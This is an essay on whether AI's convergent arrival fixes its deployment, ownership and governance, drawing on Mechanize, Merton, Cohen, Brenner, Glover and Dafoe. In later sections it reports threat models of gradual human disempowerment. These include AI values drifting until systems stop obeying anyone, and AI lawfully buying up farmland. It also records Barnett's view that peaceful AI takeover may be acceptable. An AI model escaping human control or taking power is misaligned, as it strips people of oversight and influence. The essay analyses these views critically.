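# Would AI have come anyway, and does that settle who controls it? Convergent capabilities and the choice of deployment, ownership and governance

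## What it means to say AI would have come anyway

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating, programming or reading medical scans. Many people inside and outside the field believe that roughly the same systems would have appeared whichever companies and countries built them. They think that if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had never existed, another laboratory would have released a similar chatbot, perhaps a year or two later. This belief is called convergence, meaning that the same capability would appear at about the same time across a wide range of possible histories.

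People often go further and conclude that if the capability was coming anyway, so were its social results, including who uses it, who owns it, which rules bind it, and whether most people keep any influence. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), written for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, is one of the bluntest statements of this argument. It argues that physical limits and economic incentives have already roughly fixed the course of civilization, so AI that fully replaces workers will come, and we can only choose whether to speed it up or wait for someone else to.

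Barnett and colleagues base part of their argument on the Aztecs and the Spanish, who developed apart for more than 10,000 years yet both ended up with irrigation, street grids, currency, nobles and tax officials. They conclude that "certain technological and social structures must emerge at given developmental stages". But a technology like irrigation is different from a social structure like nobility. A river and a dry field help explain why people dig a canal, but they explain much less about who owns it, so evidence that every society digs canals may tell us little about ownership.

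### Five terms

A capability is something a technology can do, regardless of its design, its maker or its use. For example, writing a working computer program from a request in plain English is the same capability in an American product and a Chinese one.

Deployment is how people release and use a capability, including which tasks they use it for, who gets to use it, and what role is left for people. The same capability can be deployed in different ways. For example, radiologists at one hospital might use an AI model's reading of a scan as a second opinion, while another hospital might let the same model clear normal scans on its own and pass only the doubtful ones to radiologists.

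Ownership concerns who holds the legal rights to a technology and to the income from it. A developer can keep a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model behaves) on its own computers and charge for access, or it can publish them, which lets anyone with suitable hardware run the model without paying the developer.

Governance means the laws, agreements and oversight bodies that constrain developers, owners and users. For example, a law could require a human official to review every benefit claim that an AI system refuses. Another example is a progressive tax on revenue from AI, which the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours lists as a possible remedy in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*.

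Gradual disempowerment is a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors use the phrase for the worry that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and will need them less. 80,000 Hours imagines a corporate board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. The board keeps all its legal powers, but it can't overrule the systems without harming the company.

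### Why people expect convergence

The usual evidence that an invention would have come anyway is that several people made it independently at about the same time. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber wrote about such cases in 1917, and in 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they judged inventions inevitable once the preconditions are in place. Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, quotes them on the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have devised: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" The sociologist Robert Merton had 261 cases by 1961, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily. In a passage reproduced in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he argued that all scientific discoveries could in principle be made independently by more than one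 person, and that a discovery made only once needs a special explanation. More recently, Brian Potter used the AI model Claude to assess whether a wide range of inventions could have come much earlier. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that most could not, which suggests that inventions tend to come soon after they become possible. AI seems to fit this pattern. Barnett and colleagues infer from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Since then, several developers have reached similar levels within months of one another. This evidence is suggestive, but as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, lists of simultaneous inventions prove that independent discovery can happen and leave open how often it does.

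### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that AI would have come anyway may mean any of these:

- Arrival: the capability appears whoever abstains from building it.
- Contingency: the social arrangements around the capability could have been different.
- Choice: some identifiable actor, alone or with others, could bring about different arrangements by an action available to them.

A person can accept arrival and contingency and still deny choice. Most of the confusion in this debate comes from treating evidence about arrival as evidence against contingency or choice.

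Even the claim that AI would have arrived anyway is conditional. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. He worried that nobody can say how many researchers it takes to make success likely within a given time, because historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. He added that a funding agency that cut the field to one or two grants to avoid duplication might make the discovery "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

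Merton was writing about research grants, but his point also applies to AI. His condition still holds if one laboratory stops, because the others keep working, but it would not hold if they all stopped together. "Whoever abstains" therefore has to mean any one developer, or a few. The lists of simultaneous inventions don't support the stronger reading, that the technology would arrive even if everybody abstained.

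In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) studied the dispute over whether human-level AI will transform society and found that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how history works. They add that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to get there first. This pressure draws in more investigators, which Merton said makes a discovery hard to avoid.

### Contingency

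In the philosophy of history, *Historical contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 1997) defines an outcome as more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions, and more necessary the less sensitive it is. Contingency is therefore a matter of degree. Necessity is also distinct from causation, since necessary and contingent outcomes can both have causes.

*Replaying Life's Tape* (Beatty, 2006) illustrates this with a marble in a bowl. Wherever the marble is released inside the bowl, it comes to rest at the bottom, so you can't tell from its final position where it started. According to the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, whose views Beatty examines, evolution does not work this way. The similar demands of swimming explain why neither whales nor fish have legs, but whales descend from four-legged animals and still have small remnants of a pelvis.

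Beatty finds two ideas mixed together in Gould's work. One is unpredictability, where the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The other is causal dependence, where different starting points lead to different outcomes. Causal dependence is the idea that matters for AI, and it doesn't require randomness. Someone who thinks history involves no chance can still believe that a different patent law or a different founder would have left the industry with different owners.

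Determinism does not settle whether an outcome was inevitable in the sense people care about. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, imagines bundles of possible histories, each history fully determined from start to finish. In one bundle, histories that begin close together drift far apart. In another, they end up in nearly the same place. Only the second bundle has an inevitable ending in this sense. Bouterse's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. One can believe that the laws of nature determined his death and also that, in a very slightly different world, he lived and the First World War did not happen.

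The answer also depends on how we describe the outcome. Beatty reports a study of *Anolis* lizards on Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico by the biologist Jonathan Losos and colleagues. Each island has a short-legged lizard that lives on twigs and a longer-legged one that lives on trunks and the ground, along with two other types, but no species lives on more than one of the islands. The outcome therefore recurs on all four islands if we describe it as a twig lizard, but not if we specify a particular species. Ben-Menahem (2016), in *If Counterfactuals Were Excluded from Historical Reasoning*, makes the general point that claims about what would have happened are sensitive to the description they use, though evidence can still confirm or refute them.

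The same holds for AI. "A machine that writes programs" is a description by function, like "a lizard that lives on twigs", and it favours the case for convergence about as much as any description could. Each added detail, such as the year, design, firm or price, makes it easier to imagine a different outcome. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy takes a similar view of technology in general. He expects major technological paradigms to appear eventually in almost any rerun of history, but thinks policy can still considerably influence their timing, sequence and details.

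It is more useful to ask what about AI is contingent, and on what, than to ask how contingent AI is. Martin (2013) recommends this approach in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, having found that scholars who argue over whether science could have gone differently tend to be talking about different things: the questions scientists ask, the evidence they collect, or the theories they prefer. For AI, this approach gives questions that researchers can investigate. An AI capability may depend very little on which firm builds it, while its ownership may depend heavily on company law, and its deployment on what hospitals and employers already do.

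### Contingency without anyone choosing

The fact that something could have been different doesn't mean that anyone can change it, as Gould's own case shows. He thought that the animals that survived the extinctions of the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, may have done so through something like a lottery. If so, the presence of human beings on Earth is highly contingent, but nobody was around to choose it.

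The same thing can happen when many people are involved. A hundred accountancy firms might each want to keep a human partner in charge of every audit, provided that the others did the same. A firm that does so alone charges more than its rivals and loses its clients, so one by one the firms hand their audits to AI. The outcome is contingent, because a professional rule adopted ten years earlier would have prevented it, but no single firm can prevent it now. Whether the outcome is open to choice depends on whether the firms can bind one another or a regulator can bind them all.

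That can change. Replying to Mechanize in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit grants that humanity is not currently a very coordinated agent, but he sees a trend towards more deliberate large-scale action and faults the Mechanize essay for ignoring the possibility. He thinks a civilization that could act on its intentions could steer among possible technologies. If he is right about the trend, some outcomes that are contingent today will be open to choice later. The reverse can also happen. A decision that one government could make this year might, in ten years, need the consent of twenty governments or of a handful of very rich companies.

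### The missing premise

Even if an AI capability would have arrived no matter who declined to develop it, it does not follow that its social results would have arrived too. A defender of that inference has to add one of two premises. The first is that the social results depend on the capability alone. The second is that the capability also determines deployment, ownership and governance, and through them the results.

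I̶t is hard to make the first candidate work for gradual disempowerment.

A model displaces nobody until someone uses it. In the scenarios that 80,000 Hours describes, people lose influence only when someone, such as a trading firm, a politician or a ministry, decides to use AI. A more serious claim is that capability determines the arrangements around it. This is a form of technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops largely by its own logic and largely shapes society. The best-known example is Karl Marx's remark that the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, credits this remark with launching the modern debate.

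A defender can argue that only one arrangement suits the technology, or that several would work but competition eliminates all except one. Barnett and colleagues make the second argument, since they expect any nation that declines to adopt AI to fall far behind. Yet they also allow that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible", and they reserve their firmest language for the claim that nobody can forgo a powerful technology entirely. Because regulating use is a form of governance, their account leaves at least some of the governance unsettled even if AI is certain to arrive.

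People have sometimes had a capability and not deployed it. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people can push carts too. Either way, knowing how to make wheels did not by itself lead the Aztecs to build carts. The example is a weak guide to what happens under strong competition, where a neighbour with carts might have pushed the Aztecs to build them.

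Believing in determinism also doesn't commit anyone to welcoming the result. Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, calls himself a technodeterminist and is worried for that reason. He argues that citizens would not necessarily have great lives if governments stopped depending on them for economically valuable work. They would have to rely on the kindness of their rulers, or on whatever power they had when nobody needed their work.

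### An example with invented figures

Some arithmetic shows how much the missing premise matters. All the figures here are invented, and only the relations between them are of interest.

Suppose the capability arrives with probability 0.95. Under arrangement A, firms replace staff wherever doing so is cheaper and a few owners collect the income, and disempowerment follows with probability 0.6. Under arrangement B, the law keeps people in charge of important decisions and spreads the income more widely, and disempowerment follows with probability 0.2. The overall risk of disempowerment is 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 under A and 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 under B, so choosing B reduces the risk by 0.38.

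If competition turns nine in ten B arrangements back into A, the choice has a lasting effect only one time in ten, and the cut shrinks to 0.038. If instead B always lasts but the capability has only a 0.5 probability of arriving, the cut is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20.

| Invented case | Risk under A | Risk after choosing B | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival 0.95, B lasts | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Arrival 0.95, nine in ten revert to A | 0.57 | 0.532 | 0.038 |
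| Arrival 0.5, B lasts | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

In general, the cut equals *p* × (*a* − *b*) × *s*, where *p* is the chance that the capability arrives, *a* and *b* are the chances of disempowerment under arrangements A and B, and *s* is the chance that B lasts. The cut grows with *p*, so near-certain arrival makes the choice of arrangement matter more, provided the arrangement lasts, although people usually take inevitability to imply the opposite.

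If a campaign to stop the capability itself lowered the chance of arrival from 0.95 to 0.90 and left arrangement A in place, the risk would fall by 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03. That is less than a tenth of the reduction from a lasting B, and close to the reduction from B when nine in ten revert.

The formula is crude. It assumes that choosing B doesn't affect whether the capability arrives, and it treats an arrangement that lasts fifteen years and then collapses as if nobody had ever tried it. But it shows where people disagree. Someone who thinks the capability settles everything else believes that *a* and *b* are nearly equal, or that B was never really available. Someone who thinks competition settles it can accept a large gap between *a* and *b* but will put *s* close to zero. Someone who thinks use, ownership and rules remain open must believe that the gap is substantial and that *s* is well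 above zero. We can't estimate the gap or *s* from a list of simultaneous inventions, however long.

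## The case that capabilities settle the rest

Some people think that a technology, once it exists, leaves only one workable way to use, own and govern it. If they are right, the hypothetical arrangement B, in which the law keeps people in charge and spreads the income, was never available. Barnett and colleagues come closer to this view than most current writers on AI, although they argue at length for only part of it. The case for the rest relies on older arguments by an economist and a philosopher who both started from Marx.

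### The Mechanize argument

Barnett and colleagues begin with the order in which inventions arrive, which they call the tech tree. People had to learn to grind lenses before they could build a telescope, and to generate electricity before they could light a house with it. Barnett and colleagues think people discover this order rather than design it. One of their examples is the process for smelting aluminium, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found independently in 1886.

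They add that isolated societies reached similar technologies when they faced similar problems, much as vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. They explain this by arguing that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Up to this point they have mostly discussed technologies, but in the sentence about what "must emerge" at each stage of development, they include "social structures" as well as technological ones.

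Barnett and colleagues support that addition by comparing the Aztecs with the Spanish, who also shared monarchy and standing armies. This is some evidence, since neither people could have copied the other. But it is a single pair of societies, and they don't explain how the technologies would produce the institutions. In 1519, when Cortés reached Mexico, Venice had much the same technology as Spain but was a republic that elected its head of state, although it too had hereditary nobles. The comparison with eyes has a similar gap. Eyes converge through natural selection, because animals that see badly leave fewer offspring, but the comparison doesn't identify an equivalent process for institutions.

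Barnett and colleagues argue that people can give up a technology only when they have a good substitute. The United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations because it had coal, oil and gas, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. They consider human cloning a weak counterexample because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage. Even if they are right, their argument is about whether people develop a technology at all, and is little evidence about who ends up controlling it.

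Last, they argue that full automation will outcompete tools that assist people. In their example, someone cleaning a room with a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still has to be there, but a thousand autonomous robots can clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody present. They expect AI to assist workers while its abilities are limited and to replace them in the long run.

This argument about deployment is convincing where the customer wants only a clean room. It is weaker where people care who does the work, and Barnett himself expects some service jobs to survive because customers prefer a human. It also has no bearing on ownership, because the thousand robots would have the same advantage over a person with a vacuum cleaner whether they belonged to one company, a thousand households or the city council.

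### How a machine could shape a society

In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner asked how a mill could "give" anyone a society, as Marx had said of the hand-mill and the steam-mill. He accepted that technologies follow a rough sequence, partly because each needs skills and industries that take time to build. James Watt's steam engine, for example, needed people who could cast large iron cylinders accurately.

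Heilbroner then described two ways a production technology affects social life. First, it needs a particular kind of workforce. The craftsmen of the late Middle Ages could work at home or in a small workshop, at hours that varied with the season. The steam-powered factory needed less-skilled workers who came to one place and kept to the machinery's timetable. Second, a technology needs a particular kind of supervision. A master and his man in a workshop can settle things between themselves, but a complicated factory needs managers and a system of controls.

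He put limits on this argument. The Soviet Union had much the same industrial machinery as the capitalist countries but no capitalists, so he thought Marx should have written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. He said nobody could tell whether computers would bring "the latter-day capitalist or the commissar", but they would surely bring technicians and bureaucrats. He also repeated a warning against giving machines too much credit. Engineers liked to say that the typewriter had brought women into office work, yet Japan had women office workers who hardly used typewriters.

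Heilbroner's argument therefore covers the organisation of work but not ownership. It is also difficult to apply to AI, because both of his mechanisms depend on the people who operate the machines. A mill owner in 1850 needed workers at the looms at six in the morning, and that requirement shaped whole towns. If Barnett and colleagues are right about full automation, the owner of a future factory will need almost no workers, and this constraint on how society is organised will weaken. Heilbroner noticed that automation might drastically reduce the need for labour, but he didn't pursue the consequence.

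He also thought that technological determinism applied mainly to one period, beginning in the eighteenth century, when markets spread new machines quickly and governments had few means of directing them. Technology therefore came to feel like an outside force. He expected the problem to last until people built much stronger public control over technology. On this view, machines shape society most when governance is too weak to direct them.

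### Why ownership might follow technology

The philosopher G. A. Cohen went further than Heilbroner. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), he argued that technology explains ownership too. In Marx's terms, which Cohen used, the productive forces are roughly the technology and skills people use to produce things. The relations of production are the forms of ownership and control under which they do it, such as slavery, serfdom or wage labour for a private company.

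Cohen built his theory on the development thesis, which holds that the productive forces tend to grow throughout history. Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, set out his reasons. People want more than they have, are intelligent enough to find better ways of getting it, and are rational enough to use them. People who have a better plough don't go back to a worse one except in extraordinary circumstances.

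Cohen's primacy thesis is that the level of the productive forces explains the relations of production far more than the reverse. Cohen thought, for example, that slavery could not be the general condition of workers in a society with computers, because workers educated enough to run the computers would revolt and win. But slavery would then also rule out advanced technology, so this incompatibility alone gives neither priority. The argument for primacy also needs the development thesis, which holds that technology tends to keep growing. If it does, it will eventually outgrow the form of ownership around it. People won't give up the gains forever, so they will change the form of ownership to the one that best suits further growth.

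The link between the two theses is a functional explanation, which explains something by its effects. The anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, for instance, explained the magic rituals of fishermen in the Trobriand Islands by saying that they calmed the fishermen's fear of dangerous waters. Cohen argues that such an explanation doesn't put the effect before the cause, because it refers to a disposition, a fact about what would happen under certain conditions, and this fact holds before the thing it explains. Suppose steam power would spread quickly in some country if employers could hire freely, and slowly if guilds controlled every trade. That is true before anyone changes the law, and in Cohen's theory it helps explain why people change the law and keep the new one.

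We can apply Cohen's argument to AI. Suppose AI improves fastest when a few companies own the largest models and keep the profits. A country that nationalized the models would then get new medicines and cheaper goods later than it could have, and eventually its citizens would want the old arrangement back. Concentrated private ownership would last because it helps AI improve. This is a better argument that capability settles ownership than anything in the Mechanize essay. It also gives human decisions a proper role, because Cohen expects the outcome to follow from what rational people will choose, whereas Barnett and colleagues expect roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now".

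Cohen's theory produced one impressive prediction. He wrote in 1978 that a socialist revolution would end in a return to capitalism if it came before the economy could produce a massive surplus. The Soviet Union collapsed thirteen years later, and he saw this as confirming a key tenet of the theory, according to Jacobin's *If You Want to Understand Marxism, Read G. A. Cohen* (2022). But this is only one case, and historians have other explanations for it. The Soviet system had also lasted about seventy years, so most of its citizens had never lived under any other.

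Cohen, though, matched capitalism with a moderately high surplus and a classless society with a massive one. If AI produces a massive surplus, his theory points towards the end of private owners' dominance. Keller, who also believes that production shapes society, fears that people will lose their influence once governments no longer need their work. So two thinkers who agree that technology largely decides the form of society can expect opposite societies from the same technology. AI also weakens Cohen's example of slavery and computers, which relies on educated workers whom the owners need. People whose work isn't needed can still revolt, but they can't stop production by going on strike.

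### Who would bring the new institutions about

Levine and Wright accept that functional explanations can be legitimate in social science if some mechanism brings about the useful result, but they don't think Cohen has such a mechanism. His theory identifies which classes have an interest in changing the form of ownership, but a class also needs what they call capacities, meaning the organisation, ideas and material resources to win the struggle. Without these, a group can have an overwhelming interest in a change for centuries and never be able to make it.

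Cohen answered that most people benefit from thriving production, so "the class best placed to deliver it attracts allies". Levine and Wright replied that new technology can weaken the people who would have to act. Better telecommunications and transport let companies spread production over several countries and exploit the divisions between workers. Managers came to hold technical knowledge that workers on the factory floor lacked. Even a group that could win might not try, because the struggle itself would require too much sacrifice.

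They also question whose reasons count as rational. They suggest that most peasants under feudalism would have preferred an economy with no lords and no growth to one with lords and very slow growth. The lords wanted revenue for their wars, and they prevailed because they had the power. If growth from AI mainly benefited AI's owners, most people might likewise prefer slower growth and a larger share of the income.

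The same objection applies to a hopeful version of Cohen's theory. Suppose giving every citizen a share in AI companies would make AI develop faster, perhaps because people would stop resisting it. Some government would still have to pass a law requiring this, and current shareholders might be able to block it.

### Serfdom after the Black Death

The best-known historical case against this kind of determinism comes from medieval farming. *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (Brenner, 1976) examines what happened to serfdom after Europe's population collapsed in the fourteenth century. Serfs were peasants whose lord could restrict their movements and demand payments beyond the customary rent. After the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in the late 1340s, lords everywhere had too few tenants.

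One can argue equally well that this should have freed the serfs, since lords had to compete for them, or that it should have tightened serfdom, since lords who were losing income had more reason to tie down the peasants they still had. Brenner found that both happened. In England the lords tried to hold wages down by law and charged fees too high to pay for permission to leave, but peasants revolted and ran away, and serfdom was disappearing by the fifteenth century. In Catalonia the struggle lasted until 1486, when peasants who had raised whole armies won their freedom and secure rights to their land. East of the Elbe, in Brandenburg, Pomerania, East Prussia and Poland, the lords won, and some of the freest peasants in Europe gradually became serfs.

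Brenner concluded that the outcome depended on power, and he looked for its source in the villages. In western Germany, peasants had spent generations managing common land together and defending it against lords. Many villages had won the right to elect their own magistrates and had written charters recording what the lord could demand. In the east, lords had organised the settlement of the land. Villages there were smaller, usually had a single lord, and often had a headman who represented him. The main exception, a peasant rising in East Prussia in 1525, supports this explanation. It was the only large one in north-eastern Europe in this period, and it centred on a district where settlement by the lords had left the old peasant communities largely intact.

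Trade doesn't explain the difference either. Peasants in north-western Germany gained control of much of the grain trade while those in the north-east were losing their freedom, although both regions grew grain for the market. The end of serfdom also didn't determine who owned the land. In France many peasants kept secure rights to small plots, while English landlords built up large farms and leased them to tenants who hired labourers.

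The comparison has limits, because a plague is not a new technology and because east and west did not suffer quite the same shock. *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)* notes that the population crash hit the more urbanised parts of western Europe disproportionately hard. Brenner still shows that a very strong economic pressure need not determine the form of ownership, and that organisations built long before the pressure arrived can decide the result.

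Cohen could reply that his theory is about the long run. Serfdom held back farming in the east, and it did not last. Prussia began to abolish it in 1807, after Napoleon had defeated its army, and Russia followed in 1861, after losing the Crimean War. On this reading, Brenner has explained only why serfdom took so long to give way to the development of the productive forces.

The reply is fair, but it makes the theory less useful as a guide to AI. The delay lasted more than three centuries in parts of eastern Europe, and the eventual outcome would have been little comfort to anyone who lived through it. The reply also relies on military defeat to end the old arrangement, which makes it an argument about competition between states. And it assumes that the losing side survives with enough strength to benefit when the arrangement ends, whereas the worry about gradual disempowerment is that people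 might not.

### Hasten or wait

Barnett and colleagues conclude that "the only real choice" is whether to hasten full automation or to wait for others to start it. An engineer who accepts this has little reason to refuse a job at Mechanize, since someone else would build the same thing.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in his 1975 paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did the research, but correctly points out that another scientist will take the job if he refuses. Glover notes that a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could make the same excuse, and that few of us would take it seriously from them. He also thinks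 that anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't help much. Fully described, the question is what would happen if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take it, and the answer is again that nothing would change. Glover thinks the side effects of refusing are more promising. A scientist who refuses can do useful research instead, may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover admits that these reasons may not be enough for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. They weigh more for someone famous, and his example is Bertrand Russell. A leading AI company is more like Russell than the obscure scientist, because competitors, investors and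 governments watch what it does.

Glover also discusses cases in which each person's contribution is too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. Feeling guilty, they return the next week and each take a single bean from every bowl, so that no bandit does any villager noticeable harm. The villagers are as hungry as they were after the first raid. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total.

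Suppose fifty companies each bring full automation forward by one week. No government would notice a single week, but together the companies take away almost a year that governments could have used to prepare. Each company is responsible for a fiftieth of that lost time and a fiftieth of any good that comes from having the technology sooner. So a developer who "hastens" full automation makes a difference even if its arrival is certain. Barnett and colleagues must agree, because they recommend speeding it up for its benefits.

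"Someone else will build it" is a good excuse only if the other builder would act the same way in every respect that matters. Imagine two companies that can both build a system for deciding benefit claims. The first would sell it only to agencies that keep an official to review refusals, and the second would sell it to anyone. If the first company drops out, the second can still supply the system, perhaps six months later, but agencies will be able to buy it without keeping an official to review refusals.

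How much its terms matter depends on whether they last. If agencies can save money by switching to the second company, the review requirement may disappear within a year unless a rule binds both companies to it. The example also gives no general reason to stay out of AI. A developer that would release a system on better terms than its rivals has some reason to build it first, as long as joining the race doesn't make the rivals hurry and cut corners. But these are real choices about deployment that "hasten or wait" leaves out.

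### Would a peaceful loss of power be bad?

Someone might accept all this and still think the choice of terms matters little, because people would do well even if AI systems ended up in charge. Barnett has defended a similar view in the online discussion of Kulveit's reply to Mechanize. He distinguishes violent disempowerment, in which AI systems seize power by force, from peaceful disempowerment, in which people hand over power through legal and economic processes, by hiring AI systems, trading with them and granting them rights. He considers the violent kind wrong but thinks the peaceful kind would probably be "morally good, or at least morally neutral". He also argues that faster AI development could save billions of lives through medical advances, and that this justifies accepting some risk of violent disempowerment.

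Barnett's earlier writing was gloomier. In a 2023 comment, he described a scenario in which AI takes over nearly all work, people retire and keep only their titles, and the values of AI systems slowly drift until the systems stop obeying anyone. He called the result very bad. He now says he still largely agrees with the scenario but chose his words poorly. Kulveit points out that Barnett also suggested in the comment that people might use AI to foresee this outcome and work out how to prevent it. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the claim that the future is already fixed.

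Several people in the discussion questioned whether "peaceful" and "lawful" are enough. One asked about AI systems that, without breaking any law, buy up farmland for other purposes until many people can't feed themselves. Barnett agreed that mass destitution and death would be bad, but he thinks them unlikely because automation would make it easy to provide for everyone. He expects people to live on welfare, charity, help from relatives, interest and dividends, asset sales, and jobs that customers still want humans to do. His critic replied that people who depend on such payments have lost their bargaining power, and doubted that the abundance would reach them.

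Of the income sources on Barnett's list, dividends reach only those who own shares, and welfare payments require a government that keeps taxing and paying. His optimism therefore depends on particular forms of ownership and governance, so he has good reason to care which ones people adopt. A capability that would arrive under any of them can't guarantee the income he expects.

The word "voluntary" has a similar weakness. A company may willingly replace its staff with AI, and a voter may willingly support a party that takes its policies from AI systems, without anyone agreeing to the combined result. People who started with no assets would have had little say in any of the trades. Barnett can answer that the same is already true of ordinary markets, which most people accept. But people who lose out in ordinary markets can still withhold their work or vote for a different government, and disempowerment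 would take away much of that protection.

### A determinist who fears the result

In his reply to Mechanize, Keller concedes that the way people produce things predicts a good deal about their society, and his evidence is more specific than the comparison with the Aztecs. Rice farming needs shared irrigation and neighbours who agree on when to drain the fields, while wheat suits family farms. Heavy ploughs reward physical strength, and he says that societies which farmed with hoes gave women more economically valuable work and became less patriarchal. He also cites the resource curse, the tendency of governments with plentiful natural resources to concentrate on controlling them and neglect their citizens.

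Of these examples, the resource curse is the closest parallel to AI, since a state funded by automated production may need its citizens as little as one funded by oil. But the examples only show tendencies across many societies, which is much weaker than Barnett and colleagues' claim that the course of civilization is already fixed. Keller points out that although monarchy has long been in retreat, Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult. The Amish, a religious community in North America, have also avoided many modern technologies despite strong incentives to adopt them.

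Keller disagrees with Barnett and colleagues mainly about the path. He thinks the British Empire was bound to break up, because it cost too much for a small country to run. Yet the United States became independent quickly, Canada and Australia did so slowly and calmly, and India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. These countries differed in many ways before independence, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the later difference came from the path. Still, "the colonies became independent" is true of all four but leaves out most of what their inhabitants would have cared about.

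Keller applies this to the people building AI. He doesn't want the United States to stop on its own, and he thinks delay has victims too, such as people who will die in crashes that self-driving cars could have prevented. Still, he says developers who speed up AI leave society less time to prepare, and they should defend that decision openly instead of presenting themselves as "innocent agents of gravity".

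## The case that competition settles the rest

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a process of selection among institutions, which Barnett and colleagues' comparison with eyes lacked. On his theory, a technology may leave people many ways to use, own and govern it, but competition between firms and between states removes most of them. Someone who holds this view can agree that arrangement B, which keeps people in charge of important decisions, would work well, and still expect the companies and countries that adopt it to lose to those that don't.

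### Dafoe's theory

Dafoe calls his theory military-economic adaptationism. It is about sociotechnical systems, meaning a technology together with the people, rules and habits around it, such as an army with its rifles and its way of promoting officers. Selection among such systems needs three conditions:

- Variation: rivals arrange things differently.
- Selection: the differences affect who wins customers or wars.
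- Inheritance: successful arrangements persist and spread, because the winners grow, conquer others or attract imitators.

The hundred accountancy firms from earlier meet all three conditions. They differ in whether a human partner runs each audit, the cheaper firms win the clients, and the others copy them. The process would stop if any condition failed. For example, a professional rule requiring every firm to keep a partner running each audit would remove the variation.

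Societies should therefore become more alike the stronger the rivalry between them, and the arrangements that spread need not be good for the people who live under them. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change that competition brought about without anyone choosing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of states by MacInnes and colleagues, who wrote that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory".

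Selection doesn't require many defeats. A government that sees its neighbour lose a war can reorganise its own army before anyone attacks it, as Japan's rulers did after American warships arrived in 1853. Dafoe calls this vicarious selection, because leaders anticipate what competition would do to them and make the change themselves. This makes the process much faster but less reliable, since leaders respond to the threat they expect, which may be the wrong one. If every bank believes that banks with human loan officers will fail, all of them may dismiss their loan officers, and nobody will find out whether the belief was true.

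There is some evidence that rivalry between states speeds up the adoption of technology. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that, over two hundred years, states adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated in a few of them. Government policies to promote new technology were also associated with worries about foreign competition. But this evidence is about how quickly countries adopt a technology, not who controls it. Two countries can build railways equally fast while one leaves them to private companies and the other runs them as a state monopoly.

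### Free choices and fixed patterns

Many historians and sociologists who study a single invention closely find people arguing, improvising and choosing, and conclude that technological determinism is false. Dafoe thinks they can be right about their cases while determinists are right about the larger pattern, because the two groups work at different scales. An accountancy partner, for example, can freely choose each year to keep checking audits herself. Over twenty years, though, the profession may still end up with almost no partners who do so, because firms like hers have closed or shrunk. An economist with figures for the whole profession might then see mostly determinism, while a historian who interviewed her would see no sign of it.

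Dafoe argues that competition determines outcomes most strongly when nature sets its rules, and least when law and social norms do. In a war, whether a shell goes through a tank's armour depends on physics, and no court can overrule the result. Pharmacies compete hard over prices and opening hours, but one that saved money by letting untrained staff hand out prescription drugs would lose its licence, so the cheaper arrangement doesn't win. The question for AI is therefore which kind of competition will matter more. Hospitals in one country compete under rules that its parliament can change, but no parliament governs competition between the armies of different countries.

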